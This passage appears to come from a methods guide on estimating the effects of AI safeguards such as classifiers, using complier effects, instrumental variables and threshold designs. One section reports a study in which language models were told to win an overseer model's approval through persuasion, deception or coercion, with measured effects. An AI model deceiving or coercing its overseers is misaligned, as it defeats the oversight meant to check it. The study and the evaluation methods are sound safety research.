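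Adjusting for differences between conversations is harder than adjusting for differences between single requests, because a block can change what the user writes next. If the classifier blocks a user's third message, the user may reword the fourth, and the new wording affects both whether the classifier fires again and whether the reply is harmful. Ignoring the wording means comparing unlike messages, but holding it constant in an ordinary regression removes part of the first block's effect. Murray and colleagues recommend a family of techniques called g-methods for this problem. One of them estimates how likely the classifier was to fire at each message, given everything before it, and gives more weight to conversations whose pattern of firing was unlikely. This method still requires a record of everything that affects both whether the classifier fires and whether the reply is harmful.

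### People who chose to use a chatbot more

A similar problem arises when people decide how much of a treatment they get. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomized trial with 981 people by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers assigned each participant to one mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

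The assigned conditions had no significant effects on these outcomes, according to the paper's revised abstract of October 2025. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. An earlier version put more weight on heavy use, which it said could reinforce problems such as seeing less of other people.

Random assignment protects the first result, but every participant had a chatbot, so the trial compares kinds of chatbot and can't show whether using one makes people lonelier than not using one. The trial could also have missed small effects. With about 330 people in each of two groups, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for people's starting scores.

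The result for heavy use is an as-treated comparison based on how much participants used the chatbot rather than whether they used it. Nobody assigned the amount, which averaged 5.3 minutes a day and stayed below 28 minutes for every participant. Suppose that chatbots had no effect on loneliness, but 30% of participants had a bad month that made them 3 points lonelier on some scale. If 60% of them became heavy users and only 20% of the other participants did, heavy users would still finish about 1.2 points lonelier than light users. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start of the study, but that can't account for later events, such as a break-up in the second week.

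*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries, gives direct evidence that people select themselves in this way. People who felt less connected on a broad measure of social connection went on to use social chatbots more, and greater chatbot use predicted greater loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. The association could therefore run in both directions, so the loneliness of heavy users is a poor guide to what heavy use causes.

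A daily time limit may help if heavy use makes people lonelier, but if loneliness drives heavy use, the limit may take away something that lonely people find useful. A developer considering such a limit as a safeguard can test its effect directly by assigning it at random.

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, came closer to randomizing use itself. They asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, and the other half to carry on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports 12,365 participants. Assignment to the daily conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings, lowered life satisfaction and led people to eat more dinners alone.

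In their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik made the effect of assignment the main estimand before the results came in. They treated correlations between well-being and the AI use people had already chosen as a separate, descriptive analysis. The record of application is weak because participants counted their own days of conversation and the researchers never saw what they wrote, but the effect of assignment doesn't depend on that record.

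These results point in the same direction as the association in the MIT and OpenAI trial, and they are much stronger evidence that daily personal conversations with AI can make people lonelier. They don't show that the association accurately measured the size of the effect. They also combine the effect of reflecting on personal matters every day with the effect of doing so with an AI. A comparison group that kept a diary would have helped to separate the two.

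We can learn little about a time limit from the French trial, either. Its effect comes from people who had more personal conversations because the researchers asked them to. A limit would affect people who already confided in a chatbot every day, and they would have done so in either group, much like always-takers.

### Five ways to handle an interruption

Interrupted treatments caused so much confusion that drug regulators wrote rules for describing them. In 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, adopted ICH E9(R1), an addendum to its statistical guideline. The addendum defines an *intercurrent event* as something that happens after treatment begins and affects what the outcome means or whether it exists. For example, a patient may stop taking the drug, switch to another or die. For a classifier, the equivalent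 could be a timeout that lets a request through unchecked, or a user getting past the filter.

The addendum describes five strategies, each of which leads to a different question:

| Strategy | How it treats the event | Question about the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Uses the outcome whether or not the event happened | How much does switching it on reduce harm, with timeouts and bypasses as they occur? |
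| Hypothetical | Estimates the outcome as if the event had not happened | How much would it reduce harm if it never timed out? |
| Composite | Makes the event part of the outcome | How often does a request end in a harmful reply or a timeout? |
| While on treatment | Uses outcomes only up to the event | How often are replies harmful before the first bypass? |
| Principal stratum | Looks at units defined by whether the event would happen to them | How much does it reduce harm on requests it would catch only if assigned? |

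In the invented example, the effect of assignment (the treatment-policy effect) is −8 points, and the effect among compliers (a principal-stratum effect) is −16. Murray and colleagues dislike the name "treatment policy effect" because following the protocol throughout is also a policy.

The hypothetical strategy suits timeouts because engineers can fix them. If a busy server had caused the classifier to miss a random tenth of the requests it would otherwise have caught, fixing the server would change the effect from −8 to about −8.9. This correction fails if long requests are both more likely to time out and more dangerous. The strategy is less useful for bypasses because no developer can stop all users from disguising requests.

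A composite outcome can give absurd results if the event is possible in only one condition. Counting every missed request as a failure would give the assigned condition 4,250 failures out of 10,000, against 2,250 harmful replies in the comparison condition, so the classifier would appear to raise the failure rate by 20 percentage points. A composite outcome makes more sense for harmless requests, where a refusal and a timeout that returns an error message both leave the user without an answer.

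The while-on-treatment strategy is useful for measuring pain in dying patients, because there is no pain to measure after death. But it is dangerous when users can bypass the safeguard. If a user gets five refusals and then finds a wording that gets past the safeguard, the analysis stops just before the harmful reply.

An evaluator can use different strategies for different events in the same test, such as a hypothetical strategy for timeouts and a treatment-policy strategy for bypasses. The per-protocol comparison can't replace any of these strategies. ICH E9(R1) warns that analysing only patients who followed the protocol doesn't estimate the effect in a principal stratum, because the remaining patients may differ between groups.

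### What the 2026 guidelines ask authors to report

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, brings much of this to trials that give people access to AI. Its 33 guidelines ask researchers to:

- define compliance in advance and track actual use with objective records such as activity logs, including partial use
- make the effect of assignment the primary analysis and report the complier effect as a check on it
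- compare non-compliance between the conditions
- report every exclusion with its reason, and show the results with and without the excluded participants

A per-protocol comparison applies an exclusion rule, so the last requirement would expose the problem. An evaluator of the invented classifier would have to publish −20.3 alongside −8 and explain the difference.

The guidelines also include a model sentence for stating a result, which a reviewer can use to check a reported effect. For the invented example, it might read: "In prepared risky requests, assignment to the classifier changed the rate of harmful replies by −8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.1 to −6.9), compared with a condition in which another copy acted on 10% of requests." Putting −20.3 in that sentence would make it false, because assignment didn't cause a change of that size.

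The guidelines give using the assigned AI tool for more than 80% of tasks as an example of compliance. Someone who uses it for 70% would count as a non-complier while getting most of its effect, so a complier estimate would be too large if it attributed the whole benefit to the people above that threshold. The same would happen if a system prompt counted as applied only when the chatbot follows it in at least 80% of its replies.

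The guidelines also provide wording for the effect on "participants who actually received and used AI". With leakage, that group includes always-takers as well as compliers, but the effect of −16 points in the invented test applies only to the compliers.

The framework acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following it improves research.

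## The instrumental-variable estimate and the assumptions it needs

In the invented test, an evaluator can calculate the complier effect of −16 points from the recorded counts alone, without knowing which requests are compliers. The coin flip serves as an *instrument*, something as good as random that changes whether the safeguard is applied and affects the outcome in no other way. The calculation is a single division, but it relies on five assumptions, any of which can fail in a test of a safeguard.

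### How the other groups cancel

Assigning the classifier lowers the number of harmful replies per 10,000 requests from 2,250 to 1,450, a fall of 800. If the switch changes replies only through the classifier, none of that fall can come from the never-takers or the always-takers. The classifier fires on none of the never-takers and all of the always-takers in both conditions, so each group draws the same number of harmful replies either way. All 800 must therefore come from the compliers.

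The two application rates, 60% and 10%, put the share of compliers at 50%. The complier effect is then:

complier effect = effect of assignment ÷ difference in application rates = −8 ÷ 0.50 = −16 points

The same counts give the compliers' harm rate in each condition. In the assigned condition, requests on which the classifier fired led to 250 harmful replies. Judging by the comparison condition, about 50 of these came from always-takers, which leaves 200 among 5,000 compliers, or 4%. In the comparison condition, requests on which the classifier didn't fire led to 2,200 harmful replies. Judging by the assigned condition, 1,200 of these came from never-takers, which leaves 1,000 among 5,000 compliers, or 20%. Both rates are worth reporting, because a 16-point fall removes most of the harm if the rate starts at 20% but not if it starts at 90%.

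*Inference of Sample Complier Average Causal Effects in Completely Randomized Experiments* (Zhong, Johansson and Zhang, 2023) recommends a formula that gives a 95% confidence interval of about −18.1 to −13.9. Dividing by 0.5 doubles both the effect and its margin of error, so the complier estimate is no stronger evidence that the classifier works than the effect of assignment was.

*Latent class instrumental variables and the monotonicity assumption* (Baker, 2020) credits two papers from 1994 with independently introducing the assumption that makes this division valid when there are always-takers. One was by Baker and Lindeman, and the other was *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994). Earlier results had required a group with no chance of treatment, which in a safeguard test would mean a comparison condition with no leakage. Imbens and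 Angrist proved that the ratio still identifies an average effect without such a group, and named it the local average treatment effect (LATE). *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1993; final version published in 1996) then restated the method in terms of potential outcomes and the four groups.

### Random assignment and interference

The groups cancel only if both conditions contain the same mixture of them, which random assignment provides but a staged launch doesn't. Suppose the developer switches the classifier on for business customers first and the evaluator compares them with everyone else. If business customers' requests would have drawn harmful replies 3 points less often even without the classifier, the apparent effect of assignment is −11 instead of −8, and the complier estimate is −22 instead of −16. Dividing by the share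 of compliers, here one half, doubles the error. If only a tenth of requests were compliers, the error would be multiplied by ten.

The estimate also assumes that one unit's assignment does not affect other units' outcomes. A safeguard that suspends users after several flagged requests can break this assumption if a suspended user opens a new account that is randomly assigned to the comparison condition. That user's later harmful replies then count against the comparison condition, and the safeguard appears to have prevented harm that it only moved. The evaluator could assign by device or payment card instead of by account, so that most returning users stay in their original condition.

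### A difference in application

The estimate requires that assignment change how often the safeguard is applied. Otherwise, there are no compliers to study and the evaluator would be dividing by zero. This is the only assumption that the evaluator can confirm directly from the data. It fails when a developer adds a classifier to a product whose provider already runs nearly the same one.

A small difference is almost as bad. Suppose the classifier fires on 10% of requests in the assigned condition and 5% in the comparison condition, and the test has 500 requests in each. If the true complier effect is −16 points, the effect of assignment is only −0.8 points. Dividing by the difference in firing rates, 0.05, recovers the −16, but the margin of error is about 100 points either way, too wide to show even the direction of the effect. Statisticians call assignment a *weak instrument* in this situation.

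The usual confidence interval can be misleading here because the divisor, the difference in application rates, is itself uncertain. In this test it could plausibly be anything from about 2 to 8 points. Zhong and colleagues describe an alternative method by Li and Ding (2017) that can return every possible number, or two infinite ranges with a gap between them. Either result correctly indicates that the data provide little or no information about the size of the effect. However, the method assumes that the treatment affects all compliers equally, which Zhong and colleagues consider too restrictive.

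Weak instruments also magnify small failures of the other assumptions. If a notice about screening lowers the harm rate by half a point independently of the classifier, dividing by 0.05 adds 10 points to the estimated reduction. More data would shrink the random error but not this bias.

### Effects that bypass the safeguard

The *exclusion restriction* is the assumption that assignment affects the outcome only by changing whether the safeguard is applied. As Imbens and Angrist point out, assigning by coin flip doesn't guarantee this. It makes the groups alike before the test but doesn't prevent assignment from affecting the outcome in other ways afterwards.

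System prompts are especially likely to violate the exclusion restriction, the assumption that assigning a safeguard affects outcomes only by causing it to be applied. Suppose a developer adds a prompt telling a chatbot to ask about the user's purpose before it discusses dangerous chemicals, and the evaluator counts the prompt as applied when the chatbot asks. The chatbot asks in half of the assigned conversations and never in the comparison condition, but the prompt also makes it more guarded when it doesn't ask. If harmful replies fall by 16 points where it asks and by 2 points where it doesn't, assignment reduces them by 9 points on average. Dividing by 0.5 gives an estimated reduction of 18 points, which is larger than the prompt's effect in either kind of conversation. Even the 16-point reduction can't be attributed to the question alone, because the chatbot's tone also changed in those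 conversations.

Fresh and Shin describe the same difficulty for researchers who instruct a chatbot to be uncivil. An instruction that changes the civility of a conversation usually changes other features too, some of which the researchers don't measure. They add that a complier effect would at best describe people like the troll in their example, who plays along with the incivility, and would leave out people like the therapist, who calms the chatbot down.

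Blinded placebo trials come closest to meeting the assumption, and evaluators can imitate them. For the prompt about chemicals, the comparison condition could use an equally wary prompt that doesn't mention asking. For a classifier that delays replies, the evaluator could also run it in the comparison condition, without acting on its output, so that both groups wait equally long.

The assumption can also fail when a safeguard counts as applied only above a cut-off. For example, participants who use an AI tool for 70% of their tasks may still count as non-compliers.

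No test can prove that exclusion holds, but the counts can sometimes show that it doesn't. In the invented test, the assigned requests on which the classifier didn't fire are never-takers, and they drew 1,200 harmful replies. The comparison requests on which it didn't fire drew 2,200, and they include a similar number of never-takers as well as the compliers. If the assumptions hold, about 1,200 of those replies went to never-takers and the other 1,000 to compliers. If the assigned never-takers had drawn 2,400 harmful replies instead, the same subtraction would have given the compliers a negative number. If chance couldn't explain that, the evaluator would know that at least one of the assumptions was false. The actual figures pass this check, but the check would miss a small direct effect, such as one that lowered the never-takers' harm rate from 30% to 27%.

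### When a safeguard replaces another

*Monotonicity* is the assumption that assignment never makes application less likely for any unit, so there are no defiers. It usually holds when an evaluator switches one classifier on and off, since switching it on is unlikely to stop it from firing, but it is much less likely to hold when one safeguard replaces another.

Imbens and Angrist illustrate this with two officials who screen applicants for a social programme. One official admits more people than the other, but each weighs several criteria, so the stricter official will probably admit some applicants whom the more lenient one would reject. Even if the official an applicant sees is chosen at random and affects only admission, the division is still invalid.

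Two filters can disagree in the same way. Suppose the assigned condition has a new filter, the comparison condition has the old one, and D records whether either filter fired:

| Requests caught by | Share of requests | Effect of being caught on the harm rate | Contribution to the effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New filter only | 30% | −10 points | −3 points |
| Old filter only | 10% | −30 points | +3 points |
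| Both | 30% | Any | 0 |
| Neither | 30% | Any | 0 |

The new filter catches 60% of requests and the old one 40%, so the swap raises the application rate by 20 percentage points. The harm rate doesn't change, so the estimated effect of being caught is 0 ÷ 0.2 = 0, even though being caught prevents harm in both groups the swap affects. The requests that only the old filter catches are defiers, and the harm they cause after the swap cancels the harm prevented among the compliers. The zero is correct as the effect of the swap, and a developer should take it seriously, but it is wrong as a measure of what filtering does.

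*Think Globally, Act Globally* (Swanson and Hernán, 2014) gives a medical example of a defier. One doctor usually prescribes a drug but makes an exception for patients with diabetes. Another usually doesn't prescribe it but makes an exception for physically active patients. An active patient with diabetes is a defier, because they would get the drug only from the doctor who usually doesn't prescribe it. Software is often set up in a similar way. If two customers' apps each have their own list of exceptions to a filter, some requests could be filtered only in the app that usually doesn't apply it.

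The data can't rule out defiers, but they do put an upper bound on how many there could be. In the main example, any defier must be among the 10% of comparison requests on which the classifier fired. If defiers made up 2% of all requests and firing lowered their harm rate by 30 points, the true complier effect would be −16.5 instead of −16. Defiers distort the estimate seriously only when they are numerous relative to the compliers, as they are when one filter replaces another that fires on about as many requests.

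### A test on language models

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, applied the method to AI models and checked how far its assumptions held. They had one model ask an overseer model to approve a request that the overseer had grounds to reject. Like the experiment on hidden persuasion about basic income, theirs randomized a potentially harmful instruction instead of a safeguard. In the assigned runs, they prompted the requesting model to win approval by persuasion, deception or coercion, and they left this instruction out of the comparison runs.

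Models don't always do what a prompt says, so assignment and application came apart. AI graders read each transcript and recorded whether the requesting model had made an attempt, which meant arguing for approval, making a false claim or expressing a threat, depending on the instruction. The instruction was the instrument and the attempt was the application. Smith and colleagues also calculated a filtered estimate, a kind of per-protocol comparison that kept only transcripts in which the model had behaved as its condition required. These are the results for three kinds of review combined, with over 21,000 transcripts behind each row:

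| Instruction | Effect of assignment on approval | Difference in attempt rates | Complier effect | Filtered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | +19.0 points | 93.1 points | +20.4 points | +18.0 points |
| Deception | +31.4 points | 75.3 points | +41.7 points | +34.3 points |
| Coercion | +5.9 points | 61.6 points | +9.5 points | +13.1 points |

The instruction to persuade nearly always produced an attempt, so the effect of assignment needs little adjustment for runs without one. For coercion, the effect of assignment understates the effect in runs where the model made a threat because of the instruction.

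The filtered estimates are lower than the complier effect for deception and higher than it for coercion. In reviews that checked a report against its research plan, the filtered estimate for coercion was 30.2 points, while the complier effect was 13.6. The filter kept 91% of the comparison transcripts but only 20% of those assigned to coercion, so the filtered estimate compares a small, selected group with nearly the whole comparison group.

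The two figures for persuasion are close, partly by luck. The filter dropped most of the persuasion transcripts, many of them because the model had also said something false. The overseer approved 28% of the requests in the dropped transcripts and 26% in the ones that remained. If the instruction had done nothing in the dropped transcripts, their approval rate would have been close to the 8% in the comparison runs.

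That 28% also casts doubt on the estimated complier effect, since an instruction can evidently change the overseer's decision in runs that don't count as clean attempts. Smith and colleagues checked this by looking at assigned transcripts with no recorded attempt. If exclusion held, the instruction would have had no effect in those runs. Yet approval was 18 points higher for deception and 6 points higher for coercion than in comparison runs with the same models and the same kind of review. It was 7 points higher for persuasion, but only 153 persuasion transcripts had no attempt. The comparison isn't exact, because the comparison runs include compliers as well as never-takers, but gaps this large are hard to dismiss.

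Part of the explanation is that the rules differed. A comparison run ended with the overseer's first decision. An assigned run continued after a rejection, for up to eight messages in total, so the overseer had more chances to reverse its decision whether or not the other model made an attempt. The rest probably comes from behaviour that the graders' definitions missed. In the code reviews, for example, models made claims that nothing in the materials could confirm or contradict, and the graders didn't count those as false.

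Removing this excess lowers the complier effect to about 36 points for deception and 6 for coercion, and leaves it unchanged for persuasion. About a fifth of the transcripts assigned to deception had no false claim, so an 18-point excess among them adds roughly 4 points to the effect of assignment. Subtracting 4 from 31.4 and dividing by 0.753 gives about 36.

The corrected figures are more believable than the originals, but they aren't final. Smith and colleagues note that the correction assumes the extra turns helped compliers and never-takers equally. The rough calculation above also doesn't subtract the effect of the extra turns in runs that did contain a false claim, so 36 may still overstate the effect of the false claims alone. Letting the comparison runs continue for as long as the assigned ones would have removed this part of the problem, and doing so takes little extra compute in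 any test between models.

The other assumptions were better supported, with exceptions. Attempts were rare in the comparison runs (5.2% for persuasion, 3.5% for deception and none for coercion), so few runs could have involved defiers, although the comparison runs were also shorter and gave the models less time for an attempt. For coercion, a third of the model pairs had almost no difference in application. The two Claude models expressed a threat in at most 2 of the 600 instructed runs in each of their pairs, so Smith and colleagues couldn't calculate a complier effect for those pairs. The pooled figure of 9.5 points therefore applies almost entirely to the other four requesting models.

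The estimate also depended on the definition of an attempt. When the graders counted a false claim only if the model later admitted that it had believed the claim to be false, the difference in attempt rates fell to 65.4 points and the complier effect rose to 48.0. Under this stricter rule, the graders recorded some real deception as "no attempt", so its effect was attributed to the remaining attempts. For one pair of models, the rule produced an estimate of 116 points with a standard error of 6. An approval rate can't rise by more than 100 points, so at least one assumption must have failed for that pair.

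In a separate experiment, two models negotiated a meeting time. Compared with the baseline, assigned runs without an attempt did at least as well as runs with one. Smith and colleagues rightly did not interpret the complier estimates for deception and coercion in this experiment, because dividing the effect of assignment by the attempt rate has no useful meaning if the instruction works equally well without an attempt. The effect of assignment is still valid as the effect of giving a model that instruction under those rules.

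### Applying the safeguard to everyone

A developer who plans to make the classifier harder to fool wants to know how much harm it would prevent if it fired on every risky request. The complier effect covers only half of that question. For each of the other groups, the test shows what happens in one state and never in the other:

| Group | Share | Harm rate if the classifier fires | Harm rate if it doesn't | Effect of firing |
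|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers | 50% | 4% | 20% | −16 points |
| Never-takers | 40% | Unknown | 30% | −30 to +70 points |
| Always-takers | 10% | 5% | Unknown | −95 to +5 points |

The unknown rates could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the average effect on everyone, with each group weighted by its share, lies between −29.5 and +20.5 points. The lower limit is (0.5 × −16) + (0.4 × −30) + (0.1 × −95), and the upper limit uses the other end of each range. *Bounding the per-protocol effect in randomized trials* (Swanson, Holme and colleagues, 2015) gives general formulas that produce the same limits for these counts without assuming there are no defiers.

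These limits are wide, but half as wide as they would be without the coin flip. An evaluator who ignored assignment and knew only how often the classifier fired and how often replies were harmful could conclude only that the effect lies between −50.5 and +49.5 points. Swanson and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no outcome, limits calculated without assumptions always span 100 points and include zero.

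The range narrows if we assume that firing can never turn a harmless reply into a harmful one. The effects on never-takers and always-takers then can't be above zero, and the average lies between −29.5 and −8 points. This assumption is reasonable for a gate that replaces the reply with a fixed refusal. It is less certain for the classifier in the example, which passes the request to a different model, because even a cautious model could occasionally answer something that the ordinary model would have refused.

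The effect of treating everyone can depend heavily on people the treatment never reached. Swanson and colleagues analysed a Norwegian trial that invited a random group of people to a single bowel cancer screening, which nobody in the comparison group could get. Among people aged 55 to 64, 65% of those invited attended. Screening lowered the attenders' ten-year risk of bowel cancer from about 1.4% to 1.1%. But the effect of screening everyone could be anywhere from a fall of 0.7 percentage points to a rise of 34.5, because nobody knows how screening would have affected the people who stayed away. If it wouldn't have raised their risk, the range narrows to a fall of 0.2 to 0.7 points.

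It is risky to assume that people who stayed away from screening would have benefited as much as those who attended. Over ten years, 16.2% of those who stayed away died of any cause, compared with 7.0% of compliers without screening. The groups in the invented test also differ without the classifier, since never-takers get harmful replies 30% of the time and compliers 20%. The effect on everyone would be −16 points only if the classifier lowered both rates by that amount.

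In another trial, the complier effect appears to overstate what treating everyone would achieve. Researchers randomly sent doctors a letter encouraging flu vaccination and recorded which patients later went into hospital with flu. The complier effect was a 12-point fall. Without the monotonicity assumption, the effect of vaccinating everyone could lie between a fall of 24 points and a rise of 64. Swanson and Hernán then assumed that there were no defiers, that no more than 10% of never-takers would go into hospital if vaccinated, and that no more than 10% of always-takers would if unvaccinated. Under those assumptions the effect lies between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 2, so the 12-point figure would be too optimistic for the whole population. This conclusion depends on the 10% limits, which came from judgement and not from the trial.

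A doctor can't force people to be screened, but an AI evaluator can send the 4,000 assigned requests that the classifier missed straight to the cautious model. This would measure the missing harm rate for the never-takers. A side test on the customer's app, with its copy of the classifier switched off, would measure the missing rate for the always-takers. If these rates were 10% and 25% respectively, a classifier that fired on every request would lower the rate of harmful replies by 18 percentage points on average. This forecast assumes that users would keep sending the same requests after the classifier improved.

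### Are complier effects worth knowing?

Some economists doubt that anyone should want the complier effect, or LATE. Angus Deaton (2010) compared researchers who report it to people who let a light fall where it may and then claim that whatever it illuminates is what they were looking for. Imbens (2009) quotes him as saying, "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE." James Heckman and Sergio Urzua (2010) argued that such estimates hide problems of interpretation and often don't answer an interesting economic question. Imbens's paper, *Better LATE Than Nothing*, is a reply to both.

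Their central objection is that the instrument, rather than the researcher, determines which units are compliers. Heckman (2023) repeats the point in teaching slides, emphasizing that different instruments identify different quantities. An evaluator who switches a classifier on learns about all the requests it can catch, whereas one who lowers its threshold learns only about borderline requests. Both would report "the effect of the classifier on compliers", but their estimates could differ widely and both be correct. Heckman instead proposes modeling how units come to be treated, which can also show which units the instrument affects.

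Imbens accepts that the complier effect is often not what researchers set out to estimate. He argues that a credible estimate for part of a population is better than one with little credibility for the whole. In his example, California is considering smaller school classes, and policymakers could consult a randomized experiment in Tennessee, a study of Israeli schools and a study of natural variation in class size in Connecticut. None of these measures the effect of smaller classes in California, but each should change what a sensible policymaker expects, and together they are more useful than any one alone.

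He also compares the complier effect with the result of a trial that enrolled only men. Swanson and Hernán reply that such a trial can guide decisions about men, or about everyone if men and women respond alike. But nobody can direct a policy at compliers without knowing who they are, and researchers usually report the complier effect because they don't believe that everyone responds alike, so they can't then apply it to everyone. Swanson and Hernán would rather estimate the effect on the whole population, even if that produces only a range. They also complain that many studies don't even report what share of the population the compliers are.

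The objection about unknown compliers is strong for many trials but weak for a classifier, because silent logging in both conditions, together with a record of the app's own copy, shows which requests are compliers. Without those records, an evaluator can still describe the compliers on average. *Profiling compliers and noncompliers for instrumental variable analysis with covariates* shows how to do this when the instrument is independent of the units' characteristics and there are no defiers. In the version of the invented test where a reviewer labelled the requests, 80% of the compliers were plain requests, compared with 58% of all requests. The complier effect therefore gives relatively little information about disguised requests, including those from attackers who work to stay never-takers.

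Another of Swanson and Hernán's objections does apply here. The complier effect suits a treatment that happens once and does not extend naturally to one that varies over time. If a classifier can fire at any of twenty messages in a conversation, there are far more possible patterns than "applied" and "not applied". Recording only whether it fired at least once gives a single number that mixes conversations with one block and conversations with ten.

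A developer who is about to launch the classifier as it stands needs only the effect of assignment. The complier effect (−16) becomes useful when the effect of assignment (−8) is disappointing and the developer has to choose between catching more requests and handling the caught ones better. In the example, the compliers' harm rate is already down to 4%, so a perfect reply to every caught complier would lower the overall harm rate by only 2 more points. Never-takers account for 12 of the 14.5 points that remain with the current classifier, so catching more requests could reduce harm much more.

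The critics are hardest to answer when people choose whether to use a safeguard. In a trial that offered parents alerts about their teenagers' chats, the complier effect would be how much the alerts help the families who link their accounts when offered the chance. A company considering making the link compulsory would need to know the effect on the families who declined, which the trial could not measure because those families never have the alerts switched on.

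## Instruments found in deployed systems

The instruments described so far were coin flips that an evaluator arranged. But companies often launch a safeguard for everyone at once, and they may refuse to turn it off for a random group because what gets through could hurt people. The evaluator then has to look for something in the deployed system that already works like a coin flip.

### Comments near a classifier's threshold

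Facebook uses a classifier to score each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break the rules on violence and incitement. If the score passes one threshold, Facebook hides the comment from anyone who hasn't chosen to view all comments. If the score passes a higher threshold, Facebook deletes the comment and warns its author. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used these thresholds to study 412 million comments that US adults posted between June and August 2022.

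Comparing people whose comments were deleted with everyone else would have all the faults of an as-treated comparison. But suppose the deletion threshold is 0.90. A comment that scores 0.901 is hardly different from one that scores 0.899, yet Facebook is much more likely to delete it. Comparing cases just above and just below a cut-off is called *regression discontinuity*. The Facebook version is *fuzzy* because crossing the threshold makes deletion more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A comment below the threshold can still be deleted if users report it, and other systems can exempt a comment above it.

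The side of the threshold therefore plays the part of assignment, and deletion is application. The estimate is the same division as before, made at the threshold:

effect of deletion = jump in the average outcome ÷ jump in the share of comments deleted

For example, if the share deleted rose from 20% to 70% at the threshold, and later violations per author fell from 0.23 to 0.17, the effect of deletion would be −0.06 ÷ 0.50 = −0.12. In a *sharp* design the threshold determines every case, so the divisor is 1.

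Few comments score almost exactly at the threshold, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues fitted a line to the comments on each side and measured the gap between the two lines at the threshold. A wider window around the threshold includes more comments, but they are less alike. The researchers gave more weight to the comments closest to the threshold and chose the width that minimised the expected error.

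Their measure of rule-breaking was the number of a user's later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, which they call interventions. These are the effects for first-time offenders, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Effect | Over 7 days | Over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, on later interventions | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) |
| Deletion, on posts and comments written | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | −2.0 (−10.1 to +6.1) |
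| Hiding, on later interventions | +0.01 (−0.01 to +0.03) | +0.03 (−0.01 to +0.07) |

Users just below the deletion threshold had 0.23 interventions on average in the following week, so deletion cut the number roughly in half. Some of that drop came from people posting less. They wrote 4.6 fewer comments, from a baseline of 13, and if the share that broke the rules had stayed the same, interventions would have fallen by about 0.08 from this alone. Over 28 days, the drop in posting was smaller and no longer statistically significant, while the drop in interventions remained. This suggests that people also became more careful, although the 28-day estimate for posting is very imprecise.

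Deletion also changed what other people wrote. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, it prevented about 0.95 later interventions, against a level of 1.5. The figure was still 0.88 when the researchers left out the original author's comments.

The design depends on comments just above and just below the threshold being alike. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues checked this by running the same analysis on behaviour before the comment, which deletion can't have affected, and found no jump. They also checked whether comments piled up just below the threshold, as they would if commenters knew their scores and reworded their comments to stay under it, and found no sign of this on Facebook. With a chatbot, where some users reword blocked requests, the requests just below the threshold could come mostly from the most persistent users. Using only each user's first request near the threshold, as the Facebook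 study did with comments, would avoid most of this problem.

### What a threshold estimate leaves out

The Facebook estimate holds only for comments at the threshold whose deletion depended on crossing it. It is useful for deciding whether to move the threshold slightly. It provides little information about the worst comments, because the people who post them may care less about a warning, so it can't be used to measure the classifier's overall effect.

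The design also compares deletion mainly with hiding, because a comment just below the deletion threshold has already passed the lower threshold for hiding, and Facebook has usually hidden it. Deletion might have a larger effect compared with leaving a comment fully visible. Adding the estimated effect of hiding, which was about zero, wouldn't tell us whether it does, because that estimate comes from milder comments at the lower threshold. The design also can't separate the effect of removing a comment from the effect of the warning that accompanies the removal.

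A randomized trial can get around the first limit. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. In the second, the researchers hid from a random half of members all content that scored 0.70 or more on a toxicity classifier, including content far above that threshold. Filtering changed what members saw but had no detectable effect on what they did. This supports the Facebook finding for readers but doesn't test it for authors, because the trial didn't randomize whose content was hidden.

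Newer threshold studies have used Community Notes, a system on X in which volunteers write corrections to misleading posts. An algorithm scores each note by whether people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, and X displays notes that score at least 0.4. According to *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), displaying a note raised the odds of the author deleting the post by 103%. If 10% of authors would have deleted their posts anyway, that increase in odds would raise the share to about 18%, which is less than double.

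However, users don't seem to post less misleading content after a note corrects them. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) followed users over time instead of using the threshold. Its main analysis had to leave out deleted posts, which could bias the result because notes cause deletions, but a separate check found no significant difference in later posting activity between users who deleted their posts and those who didn't.

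Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, asked whether having a first note published encourages writers to write again. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites their work as showing a 5% increase in retention. Their updated fuzzy analysis estimates an increase of 9.6 percentage points, with an interval from −3.3 to +23.5, so the effect could be zero.

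That analysis also has a weakness that the Facebook study avoids. Facebook's classifier scores a comment before anyone deletes it, but Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues had only enough computing power to calculate each note's *final* score. Publication shows a note to more people, whose ratings can then change its score, so publication may partly determine which side of the threshold the note ends up on. An evaluator using this design on a safeguard should save the score when the system acts on it.

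### Access to a tool that few people use

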